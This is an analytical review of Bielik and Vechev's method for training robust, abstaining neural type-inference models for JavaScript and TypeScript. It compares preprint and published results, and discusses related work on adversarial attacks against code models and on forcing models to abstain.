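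The condition that the loss stays about the same is missing from the flow problem too. Bielik and Vechev assume it holds as long as the relevant nodes remain connected to the prediction. But a network trained on the full graph has learned to add up messages from all the edges, so its output can shift when some are removed. The further training in line 8 has to correct this shift.

Even if one could enforce the condition exactly, it would not protect coverage. At a payoff of 1, abstaining is as good as answering correctly, so a refinement that deleted every edge and turned every correct answer into an abstention would satisfy the condition. The flow problem protects coverage better than the original because it keeps a path to whatever evidence the model currently uses.

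The method also depends on gradient scores, which are a heuristic. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a node's content, whereas an edit swaps one word for a completely different one. The scores are least reliable when the model is most certain, because if it gives the correct type a probability close to 1, the loss is nearly flat and every gradient is close to zero. Dividing the gradients by their sum still produces scores that add up to 1, but the ranking of the nodes may then be mostly noise.

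Bielik and Vechev's code also needs Gurobi, a commercial solver, to train and evaluate the models. They mention an alternative, from 2020 work with Abstreiter, that learns which edges to keep through end-to-end training and needs no external solver.

Finally, the method needs a program graph, and code that someone is still typing often has no valid syntax tree. *Learning to Extend Program Graphs to Work-in-Progress Code* (2021) addresses this by training a model to predict the edges from the text alone. The model's F1 score was close to 1 for the most frequent relations. Accuracy would be a poor measure, because a model that predicted "no edge" for every pair of words would be right more than 99% of the time. The memory the model needs grows with the square of the program's length. Predicted edges would also weaken refinement's guarantee, because renaming a variable could then change the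 graph.

Large language models are further from this design, since they read code as a sequence of tokens and each token can use all the earlier ones. A mask that blocks chosen pairs of tokens could have the same effect as removing an edge. But the mask would still have to be derived from a graph of the program, and the model would have to learn to predict without context it had during training.

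### Whether code models use the relevant code

Refinement keeps the evidence the model relies on, which may not be the evidence that makes the answer right. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (Suneja, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) measured how often the two coincide in models that detect security bugs in C and C++ functions. In this task, one can point to the lines that matter.

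They took each buggy function that a model had correctly flagged and used delta debugging to cut it down as far as possible. This procedure splits the code into chunks and tries deleting them, moving to smaller chunks when no deletion works. A deletion counts only if the remaining code compiles, contains no new bug, and is still flagged by the model. The process ends when removing any single token would break one of these conditions. They then checked, mainly with a conventional analysis tool, whether the original bug was still there. If it wasn't, the model could flag the code without it.

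One of their example programs copies 11 characters into a buffer with room for 10. The cut-down version no longer copies anything, so the overflow is gone, but the model still classified it as buggy.

Recall is the share of buggy functions that a model flags. Signal-aware Recall, their new measure, counts a flagged function only if its cut-down version still contains the bug. The table gives both measures, in percent, for networks that treat code as an image (convolutional), a sequence (recurrent) or a graph.

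| Programs | Convolutional | Recurrent | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI (generated) | 95.4 → 58.4 | 95.9 → 59.6 | 99.7 → 62.7 |
| Juliet (written as test cases) | 99.9 → 77.0 | 98.6 → 76.0 | 99.9 → 76.8 |
| GitHub projects | 54.9 → 46.2 | 61.8 → 52.4 | 69.8 → 60.8 |

The graph network lost 37 points on the generated programs, as many as the convolutional network, so representing the program as a graph did not solve the problem. The graph network kept all its edges, so this result isn't evidence against refinement. But refinement has to start from such a model, and its gradients will often point to code unrelated to the bug.

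The smaller drop on GitHub code suggests that artificial programs exaggerate the effect. On both artificial collections, the three networks agreed on more than 90% of the functions they flagged, despite their different designs. Suneja and colleagues conclude that all three had learned the same regularities in the datasets. But on the GitHub functions, none was more than about 60% accurate, so their apparent performance had less room to fall.

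The figures could be too high or too low. Suneja and colleagues treat Signal-aware Recall as an upper bound, because a different series of deletions might have led to a smaller program without the bug. But a function stripped of 40% of its tokens looks unlike anything in the training data, so a model that relies on the bug in normal code may still misclassify such a fragment. The same team's other evidence doesn't depend on long runs of deletions. A graph network with an F1 score of 99 changed its prediction from "buggy" to "not buggy" when `if (b < a)` became `if (b)`, although both versions write past the end of the same array.

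Delta debugging and refinement both look for the smallest part of a program that supports a prediction. Delta debugging tests every deletion on the model, so it avoids the guesswork of gradient scores. But it has to be repeated for each input and takes an average of 119 seconds per GitHub function. At that rate, processing the roughly 224,000 positions in Bielik and Vechev's training set once would take about 300 days of computing. Gradient scores need only one backward pass through the network.

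Cut-down programs can also serve as training data. Suneja, Zhuang and Zheng (2021), in *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection*, used delta debugging to make simplified programs that still contain the bug, and added them to the training set. They also tried curriculum learning, using code complexity to help order the training examples. These techniques improved signal awareness by a factor of up to 4.8. The approach needs no program graph, so it suits any kind of network. It encourages the model to use the right code but, unlike removing an edge from the graph, can't rule out an influence from the rest of the program.

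## Type inference with a sequence of models: accuracy and coverage

One run of this training loop produces a single robust model, which abstains on most inputs. To cover more inputs, Bielik and Vechev train a sequence of models, each on the inputs where all the earlier ones abstained. Each new model can use the types that the earlier ones predicted.

### Training one model after another

The outer loop is:

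```
1  models = an empty list
2  repeat:
3      m = a robust model trained on the remaining positions
4      if m abstains on all of them: stop
5      write the types at the positions m answers into the program graphs
6      remove those positions from the training set
7      add m to models
```

Line 3 is shorthand for the full procedure of alternating refinement and adversarial training. Line 5 adds the type to the node, either as a new attribute or in place of the node's old value. Later models can therefore read the type but no longer have to predict it. The number of models depends on when line 4 ends the loop.

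In the running example, a model can label the `parseInt` call a number from `parseInt(_, _)` alone. Once that type is in the graph, the types that follow from it are easier to predict:

| Model | Position it labels | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The `parseInt` call | The function's name and its two arguments |
| 2 | `v`, to the left of the equals sign | The type on the right, which is now in the graph |
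| 3 | `v` in `v >> 16` | The type at the previous use of `v` |

Without this help, a network would have to learn what `parseInt` returns to label `v`, whereas Model 2 only needs the rule that both sides of an assignment have the same type. This rule holds for any variable name and any function on the right, so renaming is less likely to change the predictions of a model that relies on it.

Separate models can also use different parts of the program. For example, a model needs `parseInt(_, radix)` to label the argument `radix`, but model 1 doesn't need it. Bielik and Vechev expect a single refinement for both predictions to reduce either robustness or accuracy, depending on which edges it kept. Each model in a sequence also has fewer kinds of prediction to learn, which makes it easier to train.

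During training, line 5 writes the true type into the graph even if the model predicted the wrong one. This makes no difference if the model predicts every training example correctly, but with a lower accuracy target some predictions are wrong. On a new program the true types are unknown, so the model's own predictions go into the graph. A later model may then receive a wrong type, which never happens in training, and pass the error on. Abstentions can spread too. If an edit makes model 1 abstain at the `parseInt` call, model 2 has no type there and may have to abstain on `v`.

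When no new model can answer anything, training can stop or continue with a lower accuracy target. With a target of zero, the last model answers every remaining position, so the full sequence can be compared directly with ordinary networks. Bielik and Vechev also suggest running the finished models over a program repeatedly until no new types appear, much as a traditional program analyser applies its rules.

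### The programs and the test

The experiment used 3,000 JavaScript and TypeScript programs, split equally between training, validation and testing. TypeScript is a version of JavaScript in which programmers can declare types. Bielik and Vechev took the programs from the most popular projects on GitHub, using software from DeepTyper, an earlier neural system for type inference. They left out files with fewer than 100 or more than 3,000 tokens and put all files from the same project in the same split. They also removed duplicates and near-duplicates, about 10% of the files, because a network tested on code it has already seen can do well by memorizing it.

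The TypeScript compiler supplied the true types, which it inferred from the programmers' annotations, library specifications and all the files in a project. The parser then removed the annotations, and the network had to predict the types from one file. Some labels must therefore depend on information the network never receives, and abstaining is the only reliable response to those.

Every expression needs a type, including intermediate ones, so `x + y` counts as three positions. The nine labels are string, number, boolean, void (no value), the four types for functions that return one of these, and "other". The training log in the notes on Bielik and Vechev's code lists 223,912 training positions, of which 62% are "other", 22% are strings, 7% are numbers and 4% are booleans. Functions that return a string, number or boolean together make up only half a percent.

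The edits rename variables, object fields and properties, change constants, or wrap an expression `x` in a conditional that returns `x` either way. The final test tried 1,300 edited versions of each example, compared with 20 in training. The commands in the published code specify 1,000 renamings and 300 structural changes. The test takes 15 to 20 minutes, far longer than training an ordinary recurrent network.

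Accuracy is the share of positions in the unedited programs for which the network's most probable type is correct. Robustness also takes the edits into account:

robustness = (positions where no tried version gets a wrong type) / (all positions)

The unedited program counts as one of the versions, so a wrong answer on it is a robustness failure. A network that never abstains therefore can't be more robust than it is accurate. Its robustness equals its robustly correct share, which is the share of all inputs that it answers correctly under every tried edit. The two measures can differ once a model can abstain, because an abstention counts as a success for robustness, and a model that abstained on everything would be 100% robust.

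### Networks that always answer

Bielik and Vechev tested five architectures. Two are recurrent: DeepTyper and a network with attention, which can give some parts of the program more weight than others. The other three work on graphs. The gated graph network uses the same kind of update as Allamanis and colleagues, the graph convolutional network uses a simpler update, and the graph transformer uses attention between connected nodes. The table shows the median of three runs, in percent.

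| Network | Accuracy, ordinary training | Robustness, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Robustness, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent with attention | 88.17 | 44.95 | 87.50 | 51.93 |
| DeepTyper | 88.38 | 52.42 | 87.08 | 55.15 |
| Graph convolutional | 82.56 | 49.11 | 81.90 | 49.34 |
| Gated graph | 86.64 | 52.05 | 86.07 | 57.86 |
| Graph transformer | 89.28 | 47.41 | 88.31 | 50.02 |

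With ordinary training, all five models fail on about half of the positions. Accuracy is a poor guide to robustness here, since the graph transformer is the most accurate of the five but the second least robust.

Adversarial training raised robustness by 0.2 to 7 points. The gains for the recurrent network with attention (7.0 points) and the gated graph network (5.8) were much larger than the variation between runs. The gain for the graph convolutional network was not much larger than this variation, as its robustness after adversarial training had a standard deviation of 3 points. Adversarial training also lowered every network's accuracy by 0.6 to 1.3 points.

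These robustness figures look even worse given how uneven the labels are. A program that always answered "other" would be right on 62% of the training positions, and no label-preserving edit could change its answer. If the test positions have a similar mix, it would be about 62% robust, more than any network in the table. Such a program would be useless, so robustness means little unless one considers accuracy too.

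More training data does not make the models robust. In a preprint of February 2020, Bielik and Vechev reported results with 10,000 training programs, ten times as many as before. The accuracy of the ordinary graph transformer rose from 89.33% to 93.36%, but its robustness fell from 54.86% to 54.37%. Adding adversarial training raised robustness to only 56.92%.

### Coverage and the last model

In the published experiments, a single model that could abstain predicted types for 17% to 20% of the positions, while a sequence of seven or eight models did so for about 30%. Each additional model added about two percentage points of coverage on average.

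The sequence might have been longer without the eight-model limit in the command given with the code, which can end the loop before a new model abstains on every input. But with gains this small, a few more models would probably not have changed the results much.

Some of the covered positions are easy to label. Constants make up 13% of the training positions, and an ordinary recurrent network mislabelled only seven of the 29,204 constants in its first pass over the data. Two of the five answers in the running example, 1 and 16, are constants. The label "other" also counts as an answer, although it means only that the type is none of the eight on the list. Coverage of 30% therefore overstates how often the system supplies a type that would be hard to find another way.

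The remaining 70% of positions get an answer only if the last model is not allowed to abstain. The next table shows the effect of forcing an answer for the gated graph network, in percent. The final column is the share of its correct answers that at least one edit can make wrong.

| Training of the gated graph network | Accuracy | Robustness | Correct answers that an edit breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
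| Ordinary | 86.64 | 52.05 | 40 |
| Adversarial | 86.07 | 57.86 | 33 |
| Sequence with a last model that always answers | 87.71 | 66.95 | 24 |

The sequence was right on 22,033 of 25,120 test positions and stayed right under every edit on 16,819. Its robustness was 15 points higher than that of ordinary training and 9 points higher than that of adversarial training alone. The system no longer abstains, so none of this gain comes from counting abstentions as successes. Its accuracy was a point higher than the ordinary network's, although this result comes from one run and the others are medians of three.

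We can estimate how much of the gain comes from the last model. Suppose the earlier models settled 30% of the positions. Even if all those answers were correct and stayed correct under every edit, the last model must have been robustly correct on at least 37 of the other 70 percentage points, or 53% of the positions left to it. The ordinary gated graph network reached 52% on all positions. So the last model did at least as well on the harder positions as the ordinary network did on the whole set, probably helped by the types already in the graph and by its own adversarial training.

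Still, an edit could break almost a quarter of the correct answers. A tool built on the sequence could mark whether each type came from the earlier, more cautious models or from the last one. A programmer would then have an answer everywhere without trusting all the answers equally.

### The preprint's higher figures

The preprint's results were much better than the published ones, and they still circulate under the same title.

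| | Preprint, February 2020 | Published version, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited versions tried per position in the test | 230 | 1,300 |
| Robustness of the ordinary recurrent network | 4.18% | 44.95% |
| Robustness of the ordinary graph transformer | 54.86% | 47.41% |
| Full method without abstention, accuracy | 88.42% | 87.71% |
| Full method without abstention, robustness | 83.78% | 66.95% |
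| Coverage with abstention | 24.1% or 38.75% | About 30% |
| Number of models in the sequence | 5 or 12 | 7 or 8 |

Bielik and Vechev report two coverage figures in the preprint because they trained for two accuracy targets. With no errors allowed, a sequence of five models covered 24.1% of the positions. With up to 1% of the answers allowed to be wrong, a sequence of twelve covered 38.75%, whereas a single model would have covered only 18%. On new programs, the five-model sequence failed at only two test positions, where the code had a structure that appeared neither in the training programs nor among the edits.

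Some of the differences in the setup are documented. The published test tried more than five times as many edits as the preprint's. The preprint had two recurrent networks and a graph transformer, and its full method used the transformer. The 66.95% in the published version is the result for the gated graph network. The number of test positions also seems to have changed. The notes on Bielik and Vechev's code include the output of a test in which the recurrent network was 4.19% robust on 121,153 positions. The test of the full sequence covers 25,120 positions, with no explanation in the notes of how they were chosen.

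Testing a given network on more edits can only lower its measured robustness, since each edit is another chance to find a failure. This would fit the fall in the graph transformer's score, but not the recurrent network's rise from 4% to 45%, which the documented changes don't explain.

In the preprint, adversarial training alone improved the recurrent networks' results by about a point at most and lowered the graph transformer's by half a point, so it looked nearly useless without refinement and abstention. In the published version, it improves results by up to 7 points. The full method's advantage over ordinary training of the same network fell from 29 points in the preprint to 15 in the published version. The published figures are the better guide because they come from a harder test and more architectures. Bielik used the lower figure of 67% in his talk about the method later that year.

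### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, later named Bielik and Vechev's method among those that lose accuracy on the original test set of ordinary code. They did not run the method themselves.

The published figures only partly support the criticism. Adversarial training alone lowered the accuracy of all five networks by about a point, but the full sequence raised the gated graph network's accuracy from 86.64% to 87.71%. The ordinary graph transformer was still the most accurate model at 89.28%, 1.6 points above the robust sequence. The preprint supports the criticism more strongly. In it, the graph transformer's accuracy fell from 89.33% to 88.42%, and Bielik and Vechev described a small loss as an expected consequence of robustness.

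Abstention has a much larger drawback, which accuracy on the answered positions does not show: it leaves many positions without a type. A sequence that covers 30% of the positions can give at most 30 correct types per hundred positions, while the ordinary gated graph network gives about 87. Abstention is therefore a poor choice for a programmer who wants as many suggestions as possible and can easily dismiss a bad one. It makes more sense where a wrong type would do damage, for example if another program acts on the predictions unchecked.

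Li and colleagues proposed a way to avoid the drop in accuracy. Their method adds a small vector to the list of numbers that represents each name, rather than searching for a harmful new name. It uses gradients to find the vector that raises the model's loss most. Every occurrence of a name gets the same vector, and keywords such as `if` don't change. The altered numbers need not correspond to any real name, so the search can move in small steps, which the original attack on code can't do.

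The new training was tested on defect detection, code search and answering questions about code. In defect detection, it raised the accuracy of GraphCodeBERT, a network pretrained on large amounts of code, from 64.06% to 66.12%. ALERT, an attack that picks natural-looking new names for identifiers, broke 76.95% of the network's correct predictions before the new training and 65.89% after it. Training on programs that had actually been rewritten, without searching for harmful changes, lowered accuracy to 63.47%.

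So training for robustness can improve accuracy, at least on that task. But ALERT still succeeded on two thirds of the correct predictions. Although the method alters only names during training, it also helped when renaming was combined with other semantics-preserving edits. Under those edits, GraphCodeBERT's average code search score fell by 2.1 points with the new training and by 6.6 points without it. Li and colleagues didn't test the method on type inference, so their results don't show whether it would do better there than the sequence of abstaining models.

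The loss may also depend on how often the network trains on attacks. *CLAWSAT* (Jia, Srikant and colleagues, 2022) studied networks that describe Python functions in English, among other tasks. It compared attacking the network at every training batch with attacking it once per epoch, after it had trained on all the unedited programs. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Training | Unedited programs | Programs under attack |
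|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then ordinary training | 36.57 | 29.97 |
| Pretrained, then attacks at every batch | 32.97 | 32.65 |
| Pretrained, then attacks once per epoch | 42.12 | 40.70 |
| No pretraining, ordinary training | 33.33 | 26.16 |
| No pretraining, attacks at every batch | 33.03 | 32.20 |

Attacking every batch lowered the pretrained network's score on unedited programs by 3.6 points, but lowered the score of the network without pretraining by only 0.3. Jia and colleagues conclude that constant attacks overwrite what the network learned in pretraining. Attacking less often avoided the loss and gave better scores on both edited and unedited programs. Bielik and Vechev trained their networks from scratch, so there was no pretraining to overwrite, which is consistent with the small drops in accuracy they measured. A large pretrained model might lose more accuracy if trained the same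 way.

### Training cost and later use

The main practical drawback of the sequence is that it takes hours to train. Each model needs the types found by the earlier ones, so the models can't be trained in parallel, and each needs its own rounds of refinement and adversarial training. The models must also run in order on new programs, and a tool that suggests types in an editor would have to rerun them whenever the code changes.

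Those hours are a modest amount of time for 1,000 training programs and small networks, whose hidden layers had only 128 units. The time would matter more with a larger network, because training a sequence of models multiplies the time needed to train one.

No one seems to have independently replicated the results or adapted the method to another task. Later work on robust code models mostly cites the method in passing, and neither Li and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues tested it. The model abstains when it is unsure of the type, whether or not anyone has edited the program, so Jia and colleagues are wrong to describe the method as a way to decide whether an input is adversarial.

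Type inference also suits a sequence of models unusually well. A single program contains hundreds of positions, and the type at one often determines the type at another. Bielik and Vechev note that annotation helps only if a program contains several positions to predict. A model that predicts a function's name or whether it has a bug makes one prediction for the whole function, so later models have no further predictions to make from it. On such tasks, a sequence could still let each model specialise in different inputs, but without the chain of inference that leads from `parseInt` to `v`.

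## Attacks on abstention in the type-inference system

Someone who edits a program can harm a model that abstains in three ways. The edit can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, turn an abstention into a wrong answer, or make the model abstain where it was right, which is a forced abstention. In the running example, with the threshold at 0.9, renaming `hex` to `color` does all three:

| Position | Before the renaming | After the renaming | Damage |
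|---|---|---|---|
| `substring` call | String | Boolean | A correct answer becomes wrong |
| The parameter | Abstains | Number | An abstention becomes wrong |
| `parseInt` call | Number | Abstains | Forced abstention |
| Assigned variable `v` | Number | Abstains | Forced abstention |
| Constants 1 and 16 | Number | Number | None |

The model abstains on the other six positions both times.

Bielik and Vechev's robustness measure counts a position as a failure only if some version of the program gets a wrong type there, so a forced abstention is a success. If this renaming were the only edit tried, the model would be robust at ten of the twelve positions, or 83%. Its robustly correct share would be 17%, because only the two constants keep their correct answers. The two measures are related by

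robustness = robustly correct share + share of positions with at least one abstention and no wrong type.

The software that Bielik and Vechev released with their paper, eth-sri's *robust-code*, counts both "sound" and "sound and precise" positions. A position is "sound" if the model is right or abstains on every version, and "sound and precise" if the model is right on every version.

The harm from a forced abstention depends on how the predictions are used. A programmer who uses them as suggestions loses one suggestion. But if a tool raises a warning only when the model predicts a type, an attacker could suppress the warning by forcing the model to abstain.

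### How many answers survive

The published paper reports results separately for two sequences of models, one built on the graph transformer and one on the gated graph network. The last row of the table is the product of the first two rows.

| | Graph transformer | Gated graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly on unedited programs | 29.3% | 30.6% |
| Share of these that stay correct under every tried edit | 90% | 75.5% |
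| Share of these that an edit can turn into abstentions | 10% | 23.94% |
| Robustly correct share of all positions | 26.4% | 23.1% |

The gated graph network gives more correct answers on unedited programs but fewer that stay correct after the edits, so choosing between the two models by coverage alone would favor the one that is easier to attack.

Out of every 1,000 positions, the gated graph network answers 306 correctly. An edit can force it to abstain on about 73 of these and to give a wrong type on about 2. It abstains on nearly all of the other 694, and an edit can turn 1.46% of those abstentions, or about 10, into errors. Forced abstentions are about six times as common as the 12 or so forced errors, but they don't lower the robustness score.

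Ten errors in 1,000 positions can still matter if an attacker needs only one. The training programs average 224 positions each. If the model abstains on about 155 of those, an attacker could expect to find two positions in such a program where some edit produces a wrong type.

The ordinary gated graph network, which always answers, is right under every tried edit on 52% of positions, more than twice the share for the sequence that abstains. On at least 29 of every 100 positions, the ordinary network stays right under every tried edit and the sequence does not. Many of these positions probably have the catch-all label "other". However, some edit can make the ordinary network wrong on 48% of positions, compared with a little over 1% for the sequence.

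### Two denominators in one table

The main results table in the February 2020 preprint lists accuracy, robustness and abstention side by side, which makes the models look better than they are. With 1% of answers allowed to be wrong, the sequence of models is 99.04% accurate and 99.60% robust, but it abstains on 61.25% of positions.

This accuracy must be a share of the answered positions, because a model that answers only 38.75% of positions can't be right on 99% of all positions. Bielik and Vechev's formula for accuracy divides by all positions, but they evidently didn't use it for the table.

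Robustness, on the other hand, must be a share of all positions. The unedited program counts as one of the versions, so on any fixed set of positions a model is wrong at least as often under edits as without them. If both figures were shares of the answered positions, robustness could be at most 99.04%. With all positions as the denominator, the figures are consistent. The 0.96% of answers that are wrong on unedited programs make up 0.37% of all positions, and edits add about 0.03%, for a total of 0.40%.

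When a few errors are allowed, the model gives a correct type on about 38 of every 100 positions. The preprint reports that 83.2% of these correct answers hold under every edit, which leaves about 32. With no errors allowed, the sequence answers 24.1% of positions correctly and 95.86% of those answers hold, which leaves about 23. Allowing a few errors adds about nine robustly correct answers per 100 positions, but a larger share of the correct answers is open to forced abstention (17% compared with 4%).

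### Training without refinement

The preprint also tests models that lack some parts of the method, including the graph transformer and a recurrent network that reads the syntax tree as a list of nodes. The target accuracy on answered positions is 100% for every model in the table, and all figures are percentages.

| Model and training | Answered correctly | Of these, always correct | Of these, forced to abstain | Robustly correct share |
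|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, abstention only | 8.51 | 0.13 | 99.85 | 0.01 |
| Recurrent, abstention and adversarial training | 8.67 | 0.09 | 99.88 | 0.01 |
| Graph transformer, abstention only | 2.51 | 14.44 | 85.56 | 0.4 |
| Graph transformer, abstention and adversarial training | 2.03 | 28.94 | 71.06 | 0.6 |
| Graph transformer, full method | 24.10 | 95.86 | 4.14 | 23.1 |

All five are more than 99.7% robust by Bielik and Vechev's measure. The recurrent network with abstention alone reaches about 99.9%, although for practically every position it gets right, some edit can make it abstain. The robustly correct share distinguishes this useless model from the full method, which has nearly the same robustness.

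Adversarial training did little to protect the answers. It raised the graph transformer's robustly correct share from 0.4% to 0.6% and didn't improve the recurrent network's. The share of abstentions that edits could turn into errors also rose, from 0.09% to 0.25% for the graph transformer and from 0.07% to 0.23% for the recurrent network. These rates are tiny, and the preprint doesn't give the variation between runs, but adversarial training should have lowered them. The test found no such errors with the full method.

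The full method increased the robustly correct share almost 40-fold. Coverage grew about twelvefold, and the proportion of correct answers that stayed correct under attack more than tripled. Refinement should produce this second increase, since few edits can affect a prediction once most of the edges are gone.

The growth in coverage is harder to explain. Constants make up 13% of positions in the training programs. If they are as common in the test programs, a graph transformer that answers only 2% or 3% of positions must abstain on most constants, even though their types are obvious. Ambiguous types therefore can't explain all of its abstentions.

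The accuracy target may be part of the reason. A target of no errors requires a threshold above the score of the most confident mistake, so a few confident mistakes can make the model abstain on thousands of correct answers. A network that relies on names is likely to make such mistakes. Removing the edges that carry the names could eliminate these mistakes and allow a lower threshold. This is a conjecture, since the preprint doesn't report the thresholds or the scores.

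The full method also trains five models in turn, so the comparison changes two things at once. The extra models can't account for most of the gain, though, because a single model with all the components reaches 18% coverage in the preprint, under the slightly looser target of 99% accuracy. More seriously, the comparison omits a model with refinement and abstention but no adversarial training, so one can't tell whether adversarial training contributes much once the graph is small.

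The recurrent network's results are less reliable than the graph transformer's. The ordinary recurrent network appeared much less robust in the preprint than in the published paper, and whatever caused that difference may also have inflated the 99.85% rate of forced abstention. The graph transformer's robustness changed much less between the two versions, so its results are better evidence that refinement is needed.

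### Why an abstention is easy to force

The model predicts a type only if the probability of "abstain" is at most 1 − h. At a threshold of h = 0.9, an attacker who wants to make it abstain has to raise that probability just above 0.1. For example, if the model assigns 0.95 to the correct type and 0.05 to "abstain", an edit that changes these to 0.85 and 0.15 forces an abstention, even though the correct type is still by far the most probable output.

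To get a wrong answer instead, the attacker must give a wrong type a higher probability than the correct one while keeping "abstain" at 0.1 or below. In the same example, if "abstain" stays at 0.05, the wrong type needs more than 0.475. An edit that only makes the network less certain will usually raise "abstain" first. A higher threshold makes wrong answers harder to force but abstentions easier.

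Training does not correct the network's weakness to edits that force an abstention, because at a payoff of 1 the loss is the same for a correct answer and an abstention. A search for high-loss edits therefore does not favour these edits, and training on one would not push the network back towards the correct answer.

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, designed an attack on the score itself, using image classifiers. The attack computes how each pixel affects the network's confidence. If the prediction is correct, it changes the image slightly to lower the confidence, and if the prediction is wrong, it raises it:

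x′ = x − ε · sign(∇κ(x)) for a correct prediction

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇κ(x)) for a wrong one

where κ is the confidence score and ε the size of the change. If the predicted label changes, the attack tries again with a smaller ε. Accuracy therefore stays the same, and someone who monitors only accuracy will notice nothing.

The changes can be smaller than in an ordinary attack because the image doesn't have to cross the boundary between two labels. Under the strongest version tested, about 20% of the most confident predictions of EfficientNet, a standard image network, were wrong. The attack also worked on SelectiveNet, where targeting the label probabilities did more damage than targeting the selection output. The attacker needs to know the true labels, which limits the attack on a large scale but doesn't limit someone editing a program whose types they know.

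An attack on code can't change pixels, but it can use the same objective. An attacker could sample edits as Bielik and Vechev do and, at a position the model gets right, keep the edit that gives "abstain" the highest probability. Where the model abstains and its most probable type is wrong, the attacker would keep the edit that gives "abstain" the lowest probability. Bielik and Vechev did not run either search.

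Ordinary adversarial training doesn't reliably protect the confidence score either. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared many forms of it on image classifiers and found that several made the labels harder to change but the confidence scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. They state the goal as minimising the error rate among answered inputs under attack while keeping coverage under attack above a set level. The coverage requirement prevents a model from achieving a low error rate simply by abstaining whenever someone edits the input. Bielik and Vechev's objective has no such requirement.

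Sournac and colleagues' own method trains the network against changes that distort its confidence as well as its label. The network gives each label an amount of evidence. The attack looks for the small change to the image that shifts these amounts most, and training penalises the shift. This improved the combination of accuracy and confidence ranking on images. The method uses gradients to adjust the pixels, so a version for code would have to search over edits instead.

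### What random edits can miss

The breakdown covers only randomly chosen edits. A stronger search can only find more failures, so the robustly correct shares of 26.4% and 23.1% would be no higher against a determined attacker.

If a fraction q of the random versions would succeed, the chance that n independent tries all miss is (1 − q)ⁿ. The published test used 1,300 tries. That many tries would all miss 27% of the time if one in 1,000 random versions succeeds, and 88% of the time if one in 10,000 does. In either case, an attacker using a guided search may find a successful version quickly.

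Later work on larger code models confirms that the way an attack searches for edits affects its success. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) compared ways of renaming identifiers. MHM, which accepts or discards each trial renaming according to its effect on the model, succeeded more often than a method that picks new names at random, in all cases. Many attacks needed only one new name. For models that summarise code in English, renaming identifiers in the method's declaration succeeded 88.81% of the time, compared with 27.12% for those in `throw` statements. Those models always answered, so the rates don't directly measure forced abstention, but a test that spreads its edits evenly across the code will waste many of them.

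A tester can also pick misleading names. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* replaces a variable's name with either a neutral placeholder or a real name that usually belongs to a different type, but only where the surrounding code already determines the type. The same design would suit testing a model that abstains, because the code still determines the type after the renaming, so there is no good reason to abstain.

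Bielik and Vechev also don't test inserted print statements, which did the most damage to the function-naming models that Ramakrishnan and colleagues attacked. A refined graph might block the influence of an added statement, but the reported figures don't measure this.

### How one abstention could cause others

If an attack forces one model in the sequence to abstain, the system may lose more than one answer, because later models use the types that earlier models added to the program graph. This is an inference from the training procedure, since Bielik and Vechev don't report which model in the sequence each forced abstention came from.

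Suppose an attacker wraps the `parseInt` call in a conditional that returns its result either way. If the first model then abstains on the call, the second may have to abstain on the assigned `v`, which leaves the third without a type at the previous use of `v`. A single edit would have removed three answers, although each later model might have given an answer despite the edit if the earlier types had been available.

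Training does little to prepare the later models for edits that make an earlier model abstain. The procedure writes the first model's types into the unedited programs before training the second model against edits, so the second model sees edited programs that still contain types from the unedited versions. It learns to handle the first model's abstentions on unedited code, but not those caused by an edit.

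Forcing a model to abstain could cause wrong answers as well as lost ones. In one version of the method, a predicted type replaces the node's old value, such as a variable's name. If the model abstains, the old name stays in the graph, and the attacker may have chosen it. A later model in the sequence could then use that name as evidence and give a wrong answer.

The damage may be smaller than this because a position counts as an abstention only if every model abstains. If the first model fails to label the `parseInt` call, a later one still can. But the later models trained on the positions that the first had left over, so a call of this kind would be unlike their training data. Using eight models also helps an attacker who wants a wrong answer, because only one of them has to give one. If the eight contributed equally and independently to the 1.46% of abstentions that edits turned into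 errors, each would account for only about 0.18%.

To measure the knock-on effect, one could run the later models on the edited programs twice, once with the types that the earlier models predict after the edit and once with the types they predicted before it. Any answer that appears only in the second run was lost because the earlier models' predictions changed.

### Checking every renaming

When refinement leaves very few names, a computer can try every renaming instead of sampling. Names outside the network's vocabulary typically share a single placeholder, so they add only one case. Because renaming never changes which edges survive, one can list in advance the names that can affect a prediction by following the surviving edges back from the predicted node for as many steps as the network takes.

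If n names can reach the prediction and the vocabulary has V entries, there are roughly Vⁿ versions to check. The table assumes a vocabulary of 10,000 names and a computer that checks 10,000 versions per second.

| Names that can reach the prediction | Versions to check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Immediate |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 second |
| 2 | 100 million | Nearly 3 hours |
| 3 | 1 trillion | About 3 years |

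A variable counts as one name however often it appears, because renaming it changes every use. The prediction for the `parseInt` call needs no search if the model reads only `parseInt(_, _)`, since `parseInt` is built into the language and the attacker can't rename it. The prediction for `v` on the left of the assignment depends at least on the name `v`, because no refinement can hide the node where the model makes the prediction. Checking it takes a second if the model reads no other name. The method is therefore practical for predictions that depend on at most one name, or perhaps two if a longer wait is acceptable.

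A sequence of models adds hidden dependencies, because the second model's answer for `v` depends on the first model's type for the call, which may itself depend on other names. One can check the models in order. If the first model gives the same type under every renaming, the second check can treat that type as a constant. With one name at each stage, this takes two checks of 10,000 versions each instead of one check of 100 million. If some renaming makes the first model abstain, one has to check the combinations.

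Proving that the model always either predicts correctly or abstains establishes robustness in Bielik and Vechev's sense, but does not rule out forced abstention. Checking that the model predicts correctly every time takes no more computation and rules out both wrong predictions and forced abstention.

Constants can go through the same procedure as names, since they also come from the network's vocabulary. The procedure doesn't work for structural edits, because an attacker can nest conditionals to any depth and each conditional changes the graph. The proof also holds for only one position in one program, so a tool would have to repeat it whenever the code changed.

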